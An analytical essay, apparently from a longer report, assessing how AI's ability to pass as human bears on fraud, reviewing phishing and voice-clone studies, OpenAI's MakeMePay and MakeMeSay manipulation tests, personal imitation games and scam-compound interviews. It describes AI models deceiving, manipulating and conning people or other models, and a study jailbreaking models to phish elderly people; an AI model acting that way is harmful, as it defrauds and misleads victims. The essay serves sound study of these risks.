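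Instructions that help a chatbot pass as a person can therefore make it less persuasive. In San Diego, GPT-4.5 did best with short, casual messages, which leave little room for arguments. A scammer who wants to explain a fake investment might do better with long, fluent messages, sent faster than any person could type them. The scammer's claims need not be true either, since how strongly participants felt that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate.

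This conflict may not arise in romance scams, which depend more on affection than on facts. In the WhatsApp experiment, for example, the machine did well with short messages.

### Phishing needs no conversation

A phishing email is meant to make the recipient click a link or reveal a password. The recipient may read a single message and never reply, so the sender does not have to answer questions. The message has to appear to come from a genuine source, but many genuine emails from banks and shops are automated.

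Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023), in *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, compared emails by GPT with emails that people wrote using the V-Triad, a set of rules for making phishing convincing. A later experiment, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), used personalised emails and compared AI with human experts. The click rates were as follows:

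| Kind of email | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Generic phishing (control) | 19–28% | 12% |
| Written by people | 69–79% | 54% |
| Written by AI | 30–44% | 54% |
| Written by AI with human help | 43–81% | 56% |

AI went from well behind people to level with them in about a year. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the recipients and emails differed, but the 2024 comparison between AI and experts was made within one experiment. The AI also gathered the personal details for its emails itself, and these were accurate and useful for 88% of recipients.

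Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers and compromised 11% of them, or about 12 people. The 95% interval is roughly 6% to 18%. The emails and people differed from those in the 2024 trial, so the result doesn't show that older people are harder to fool than the 2024 recipients.

These percentages don't measure how the model would do in an imitation game. A language model can write an email that works as well as an expert's even if a judge could expose the model with one question. A click is also only the start of a fraud, and some people who click will stop when they have to enter a password.

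### How developers test for fraud

OpenAI has tested compliance without human participants. Its *GPT-4.5 system card*, published in February 2025, describes two simulated games in which one language model tried to manipulate another.

In MakeMePay, the model under test plays a con artist. GPT-4o plays the target, with instructions to imagine it has just received $100 and to use it rationally. GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57% of games, the highest share of any model tested. It often asked for only two or three dollars, so it collected less in total than OpenAI's deep research model, which extracted 21% of the available money.

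In MakeMeSay, one model, the manipulator, has to make another, the target, say a secret codeword before the manipulator says it. After the conversation, the target learns about the game and tries to guess the word. The manipulator wins only if the target has said the word and cannot identify it. GPT-4.5 won 72% of the time.

This is almost the same as its 73% deception rate with a persona in San Diego, but the two tests had only the model in common. The San Diego judges were people trying to spot a machine, while the target in MakeMeSay was another machine that had not been told it was in a game. MakeMeSay resembles fraud more closely in one way, because the manipulator must get the target to comply while hiding its purpose.

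Both tests are weak because they use GPT-4o as the target. It has no savings to lose and does not get lonely, and a given argument may be more or less persuasive to it than to a person. OpenAI said in the same document that it was reconsidering its approach, because real influence operations often involve repeated exposure or emotional reliance.

By September 2026, OpenAI was also reporting on whether its models would assist criminals. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* states that the model acts more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when a user asks for help with fraud. A model that refused every such request could still be very good at conning people if someone removed its safeguards, so the result provides no estimate of *b*, *u* or *v*.

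The donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues is closer to a direct test because people gave up real money. Its main limitation as a test of fraud is that the cause was genuine and no one could lose more than £1.

The tests differ from the imitation game both in their targets and in what counts as success:

| Test | Target | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation game | A person looking for a machine | The judge takes the machine for the person |
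| Donation experiment | A person who has not been told what the partner is | The person gives money |
| Phishing trial | The recipient of an email | The recipient clicks or gives up information |
| MakeMePay | GPT-4o | The model makes a payment |
| MakeMeSay | GPT-4o | The model says a word and can't guess which |
| Fraud requests | None | The model responds safely |

A machine must seem human to succeed in the imitation game, but not to commit fraud. Researchers could measure how much passing as a person affects compliance by warning a random half of participants about the machine and comparing how often each half agrees to a harmless request.

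### What passing adds to different scams

Passing as a person is not enough to make any of these scams work, since people often refuse real people too. In the experiment that preceded Jessie, 46% of participants gave nothing to the human persuaders. Whether passing is necessary depends on what the scammer offers.

In romance-baiting, the supposed person is the main attraction, so passing as a person is probably close to necessary. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026) describes an experiment in which people rated AI-written replies as more empathetic when they were labeled as human-written. Some people become attached to chatbots they know are machines, but a scammer who relies on them has far fewer potential victims.

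Real cases seldom show whether passing as a person makes people comply. Briefly's *OpenAI shares details from thwarted romance scams* describes an operation, probably based in Cambodia, that used an AI chatbot and let men choose from a list of invented women. OpenAI estimated that it was "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month", but we can't tell from that estimate how many of them thought a woman was typing.

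Passing as a person helps an unsolicited sales offer, possibly a great deal, as the fall in purchases after disclosure suggests. It may add less to a fake charity appeal or investment pitch once the target is listening, because a machine can persuade people with a large amount of information even when they know it is a machine. In these scams, the target's belief that the charity or investment exists matters more than whether they think a person is writing.

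Passing as a person may not matter for a phishing email or a fake help page for a bank. Customers expect a chatbot on a bank's website and may give it their account details because they think it belongs to the bank. A scammer could label the fake page's chatbot as an AI with little effect on the fraud, so the fraud could work even if the chatbot's deception rate in the imitation game were zero.

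## Impersonated individuals, voice calls and human operators who use AI

A scammer who claims to be the victim's daughter or employer has to seem like that particular person, not just human, because the victim may know how that person talks. The scammer may also phone instead of writing, or may be a human worker who sends messages drafted by a chatbot. The games in San Diego, Canterbury and Finland included none of these situations. Other experiments have tested imitations of particular people, in text and by voice, and scam workers have described in interviews how they use chatbots.

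### A machine that competes with the target's friends

Wellyanto and colleagues, at the University of Illinois, call their version the Personal Imitation Game. The judge, the honest player and the impostor know one another well. The impostor pretends to be the honest player, and the judge has to say which of the two anonymous contestants really is. All three write in the same chat room for up to ten minutes, so the impostor can read the honest player's messages and adapt to them.

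The team first ran the game with people only. Ten groups of three friends played three rounds each and swapped roles, so everyone was the impostor once. In each round they discussed how to handle an imaginary emergency, such as getting a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. The impostor earned $10 for fooling the judge; otherwise, the judge and the honest player earned $5 each. The judges were right in 17 of the 30 rounds, so the human impostors had a deception rate of 43%.

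A machine then imitated the paper's lead author in front of friends who had known him for 2 to 13 years. It drew on a personality test, notes on his writing style, a 2,400-word autobiography and an archive of about 434,000 messages he had sent or received since 2013. It competed against one of his friends, who was also imitating him, in 10 rounds and against the author himself in 20 others.

| Contestants | Whom the judges chose | 95% interval |
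|---|---|---|
| A friend against the real person | The friend in 13 of 30 rounds (43%) | 27% to 61% |
| The machine against the real author | The machine in 7 of 20 rounds (35%) | 18% to 57% |
| The machine against a friend, with the author absent | The machine in 7 of 10 rounds (70%) | 40% to 89% |

None of these results differs significantly from the 50% that guessing would produce.

This experiment resembles Turing's control game more closely than any other modern one. At Canterbury the men and the machine were hiding different things, but here the human and the machine both pretended to be someone the judge knew. The judges were trying to identify their friend rather than detect a machine, and the researchers did not tell them that a machine was playing.

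Turing would compare the first two rows of the table. The machine's deception rate was 8 points below that of the human impostors, but the interval for the difference runs from 33 points below to 19 points above, so the machine could be much worse than a friend at deceiving, or clearly better. The machine won seven of its ten rounds against friends, but guessing would produce a result at least that lopsided about a third of the time.

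The comparison is also uneven. The human impostors in the first row imitated other people, mostly fellow students, in front of different judges. No human imitated the lead author while he was there to compete. In his rounds against the machine, he also had to answer two chats at once while a separate copy of the machine handled each chat, which may have made him seem less like himself. A better control would have had his friends imitate him in front of the same judges.

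The machine tended to exaggerate the author's style. Judges complained that it used too many emojis and repeated the same greeting three times, and one found it suspicious that the supposed author didn't object to an insult. The machine also made little use of the information it had about his life. One judge recognised the real author because he mentioned New Orleans, where the two had been to a bachelor party. The machine had access to the same exchange but did not use it.

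At the end of the session, the researchers asked the 20 friends whether any player might have been an AI. Six said they had suspected it, although the question may have prompted some of them to say so.

The most important rule for fraud barred judges from asking personal questions unrelated to the topic. The researchers didn't want judges to ask what they had given the honest player for a birthday, because that would have made the game trivial. But someone who receives a strange request for money from a relative can ask such a question. The deception rate therefore shows how well the machine copied the author's manner, not whether it would have passed such a check. Unlike most victims, though, the judges knew that one contestant was an impostor.

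The machine also had the author's full cooperation. Most scammers would have far less material, although someone who takes over a messaging account may find years of conversations in it.

### Friends and strangers as judges

*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared how well friends and strangers recognise an imitation. Several versions of a small language model imitated a volunteer who had contributed about ten years of private messages. For each of 60 prompts, such as a question about big cities and small ones, the judges saw the volunteer's real reply mixed with the model's replies and ranked them by how likely the volunteer was to have written them.

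Seven judges who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years ranked the real reply first most often. Another five judges, who were strangers and had read a short profile, ranked one version of the model well above the volunteer.

Strangers and friends also favoured different versions. Strangers favoured one that looked up relevant old messages but had no training in the volunteer's style. The version that did best with friends looked up messages and also had that training. A safety tester who used only strangers as judges would therefore overstate the danger to close friends and might pick the wrong version as the most dangerous.

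This evidence comes from one volunteer and 12 judges, who ranked single replies and could not ask questions. Machine imitations can also fool a person's friends. In IMPersona, an experiment that Wellyanto and colleagues describe, judges who knew a person chatted with one hidden contestant, and the best machine imitation of that person passed about 44% of the time.

Someone who receives a message from the head of a large company may be closer to a stranger than a friend, because the two may never have exchanged private messages. For *Experiencing Deceptive AI*, Zhang, Xian and Schuab interviewed seven people about scams that used AI-generated media. The interviewees had relied on familiar voices and the social context instead of checking who was contacting them. They more readily believed impersonations of people they knew only moderately well. A slight acquaintance may be the best person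 to impersonate, since the victim trusts the name but doesn't know the person well enough to notice a false tone.

### Cloned voices

Voice-cloning software uses a recording of someone's voice to generate new sentences in that voice. To impersonate a relative on the phone, a clone has to sound both human and like that relative, and researchers have tested these two qualities separately.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, played pairs of short clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. They did not mention AI. Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, put the same question to 1,290 listeners, using the voices of 100 public figures. The share of "same person" answers was as follows:

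| Second clip | Barrington and colleagues (median listener) | Tang and Groh (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Real recording of the same speaker | 100% | 69% |
| Clone of the same speaker | 83% | 59% |
| Real recording of a different speaker | 11% | 26% |

In both experiments, listeners accepted the clone somewhat less often than the real voice but far more often than another person's.

The lower figures in the second column probably reflect how much a person's voice varies. Tang and Groh took their clips from different interviews and podcasts. When both clips came from the same recording, 91% of answers were "same person", but listeners rejected a speaker's real voice in almost a third of comparisons between different recordings. A clone therefore doesn't have to be perfect, because a relative with a cold or a bad phone line may not sound quite right either.

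These tests are less informative about close relatives' voices. The listeners in Tang and Groh's experiment failed to name the first speaker in 78% of comparisons, even though the speakers were famous and the right name was among the options. People who hear their mother's voice every week would probably notice smaller differences, at least if nothing in the call distracted them.

Barrington and colleagues asked another 300 listeners whether single clips were real or AI-generated. They recognised 67% of the real voices and 61% of the clones. This corresponds to a d′ of about 0.73, so listeners who heard a real voice and a clone together should pick the real one about 70% of the time. PsyPost's *AI voice clones are easier to understand in noisy environments* reports a separate experiment in which listeners heard such pairs and picked the real voice 70.4% of the time. The close match is partly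 luck, since the two experiments used different voices and listeners, but a deception rate of about 30% seems a fair estimate for these clones in a three-player format.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that listeners could barely tell cloned voices from real ones, judging clones to be human 58% of the time and real voices 62%. The researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from all the recordings, which may have taken away clues that the real voices were human.

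Their experiment also shows that the human benchmark, the share of real voices judged human, depends on which other voices listeners hear. Listeners judged 81% of the real voices human when these were mixed with generic AI voices, which are easier to recognise, but only 62% when the same recordings were mixed with clones and the question was unchanged. A group that heard all three kinds of voice judged 72% of the real ones and 70% of the clones human. Good imitations make people doubt real voices, and Jones and Bergen expect better chatbots to make people doubt real humans in text.

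Brief training may not help people tell AI-generated voices from real ones. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, listeners' brains responded differently to the two kinds of voice after training, but the listeners were no better at telling them apart.

The researchers think that longer training, designed to draw attention to these differences, might work better.

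### Scam calls by people and machines

Ordinary sentences read aloud are a poor substitute for a scam call, so two teams compared human and AI voices reading scam scripts. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), two human speakers and two AI voices read the same openings of scam calls about bank fraud, taxes and prizes. The 22 listeners correctly judged whether a voice was human or AI only 37.5% of the time. For six of the eight AI clips, most listeners thought the voice was human, and for five of the eight human clips, most thought it was AI.

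Guessing would have produced about 50%, so a result this far below it suggests that the listeners heard a difference and misinterpreted it, as the San Diego judges did with GPT-4.5. The researchers instead describe the result as an inability to tell the voices apart. The scripts included written-out hesitations such as "um", which an amateur reading aloud may find hard to make natural. There were only two human speakers, so the result may reflect those two people more than people in general.

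Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues ran a much larger experiment with 4,100 US adults, reported in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (2026). Each person heard a recording or read a transcript of one call, then rated it. Listeners identified AI voices correctly 70.3% of the time, according to a summary of the study, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*.

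Listeners took AI voices for human about 30% of the time, and the control with human callers shows that this low rate was mostly due to suspicion rather than skill at detecting AI. Listeners recognised the human callers as human only 24% to 46% of the time, depending on the recording, so they accepted people and machines at similar rates.

About 16.5% of participants said they would or might do what the caller asked. This rose to 36.1% for a call in the cloned voice of a sister in distress, compared with 32.6% for a human caller asking for a donation and 24.1% for a human-voiced call about a grandmother. Because the stories differed, these figures do not show that the clone was more persuasive than a person. Participants were also only imagining what they would do, and "unsure" answers counted as possible compliance. The strongest predictor of compliance was how persuasive the caller seemed,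 whether or not the participant thought the caller was human.

Holding a live conversation is harder than reading a script. *Human or Machine?* tested nine speech systems available by September 2025, using recorded conversations of 20 to 60 seconds. Listeners judged real people to be human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese, but judged the systems to be human only 7% to 31% of the time. Scripted dialogues read by synthetic voices did better than most of these systems, so the sound of the voice was not the only problem. The systems followed the conversation well, but their flat emotion, regular rhythm and lack of ordinary hesitation made them sound artificial. Newer systems may have fixed some of these problems.

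*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) tested live calls by having an AI system phone 240 participants who did not know that the caller was a machine. The researchers gave participants invented confidential information to protect and warned some groups more strongly than others about revealing it. Participants generally found the calls realistic. But they had little to lose by revealing invented data, and the study did not compare the AI with human callers making the same calls.

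In *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), seven people received a simulated scam call in the cloned voice of a relative or friend, apparently from that person's number. The researchers found the combination of voice and number highly persuasive, especially for a supposed family emergency. Seven calls are too few to estimate a success rate, and the familiar number may have mattered as much as the voice. The only immediate defence the participants could think of was a code word agreed in advance.

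The security firm NCC Group has tested cloned voices on real organisations during security assessments. TechNewsWorld's *Researchers Mount Vishing Attacks With Real-Time Voice Cloning* reports that the callers obtained confidential information and persuaded staff in important positions to act on their behalf. The article gives no success rate and no comparison with callers who used their own voices.

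Choi and colleagues compared AI and human callers in debt collection, and the humans did better. But those callers were collecting real debts for a real lender. To show what a cloned voice adds to a scam, a trial would need to have human and machine callers make the same harmless request to similar people.

### Messages written by a person and a chatbot together

With real-time voice cloning, a person chooses the words and software produces the voice. In text scams, software often writes the messages and a person decides what to send.

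Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in romance-baiting operations, most of them in the compounds of Southeast Asia where criminal groups hold trafficked workers. The group included 115 low-level workers, mainly trafficking survivors, and 30 people in more senior or specialised roles, including managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

The work has three stages. Workers first contact large numbers of strangers and drop those who seem poor or sceptical. They then follow a script to build trust over weeks or months. Senior staff take over to ask for money. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages. The researchers consider this work easy to automate because it consists of scripted text. But the 87% comes from a single division and doesn't show how much of the work a chatbot could do well.

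The scripts also protect the workers from awkward questions. One survivor had to play a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry. The bosses had chosen that industry because most men wouldn't ask about the details.

From late 2024, the researchers asked interviewees specifically about AI, and all 34 said they used it in their daily work. They used ChatGPT to improve the tone of a message, translate it or draft a reply from the conversation so far. At least three-quarters also described short video calls in which software replaced the worker's face, so a brief video call is weak evidence that a match is real.

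None of the interviewees described a scam that ran without people. Fewer than 35% mentioned experiments with more automation, such as one worker using a chatbot to talk to several victims at once. Experienced staff still made the final request for money, because a mistake at that stage could waste weeks of work.

The interviewees said the main obstacle to full automation was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than a language model. Heiding and colleagues reached a different conclusion about phone scams, estimating that a human caller would lose $27 an hour, while three of the AI systems would make a profit of $1 to $3. But they assumed US wages, and an operation that pays its workers almost nothing has much less reason to replace them.

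The 34 interviewees were not a random sample. The researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and personal contacts, and several may have worked for the same groups, so other operations may have automated more. AARP, an American organisation for older people, reports a claim by Vijay Balasubramaniyan that scammers are replacing call-centre workers with AI systems. He is an executive at a company that sells protection against voice fraud, so he has a financial interest in people taking the threat seriously. The Cambodian operation that OpenAI described also used a chatbot, but that alone does not show that it worked without human staff.

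Neither "human" nor "machine" describes a conversation well when a human operator uses AI. If a worker writes a rough message in Chinese and a chatbot turns it into warm, fluent Spanish, a judge who answers "machine" is right about the wording but wrong about who is making the decisions. The worker may then write the next message without the chatbot.

A human worker and a chatbot may also be harder to catch when they work together. Suppose half of all judges test a contestant's language and half ask about the physical world, such as the view from the window. Language questions catch a worker with poor English 60% of the time and a chatbot 10% of the time, and these rates are reversed for questions about the physical world. Judges would catch either contestant alone in 35% of games. If each question were answered by whichever of the two was better at it, judges would catch the pair in 10%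 of games.

An experimenter could handle this by giving every impostor the same false role, such as the woman in the beauty industry. A scam worker alone, a chatbot alone and the two together could then take turns playing her.

### AI in the crime figures

The FBI's annual internet crime report for 2025 was the first to include a section on AI. The FBI counted 22,364 complaints involving AI, with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) puts losses from all internet crime at $20.877 billion, from more than a million complaints. Complaints involving AI therefore made up about 2% of the total and 4% of the losses.

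iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that investment scams accounted for $632 million, most of the AI-related losses. That is about 7% of the $8.6 billion lost to all investment scams. The FBI's IC3, which collects the complaints, lists another $929 million in losses under confidence and romance fraud. Romance-baiting could appear in either category.

The 7% share is hard to reconcile with interviews in which every worker used AI daily, unless most victims did not know AI was involved. The FBI can count AI only when a complaint mentions it, and a victim cannot tell that a worker used ChatGPT to translate a message. The bureau said its figures might be too low.

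Some complaints may also blame AI wrongly. Listeners in Heiding and colleagues' phone experiment mistook most of the human callers for machines, and a victim who has just read about voice cloning could do the same. Such errors probably matter less than the cases in which victims fail to notice AI, but they mean the FBI's number is not strictly a minimum.

The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. Investment scams account for most of the AI-related losses and tend to cause large losses with or without AI, so the difference doesn't show that AI doubles what a scammer can steal. The FBI's category also includes fake profiles, fake identity documents and cloned voices, so even a complete count would not show how many victims had been talking to a chatbot.
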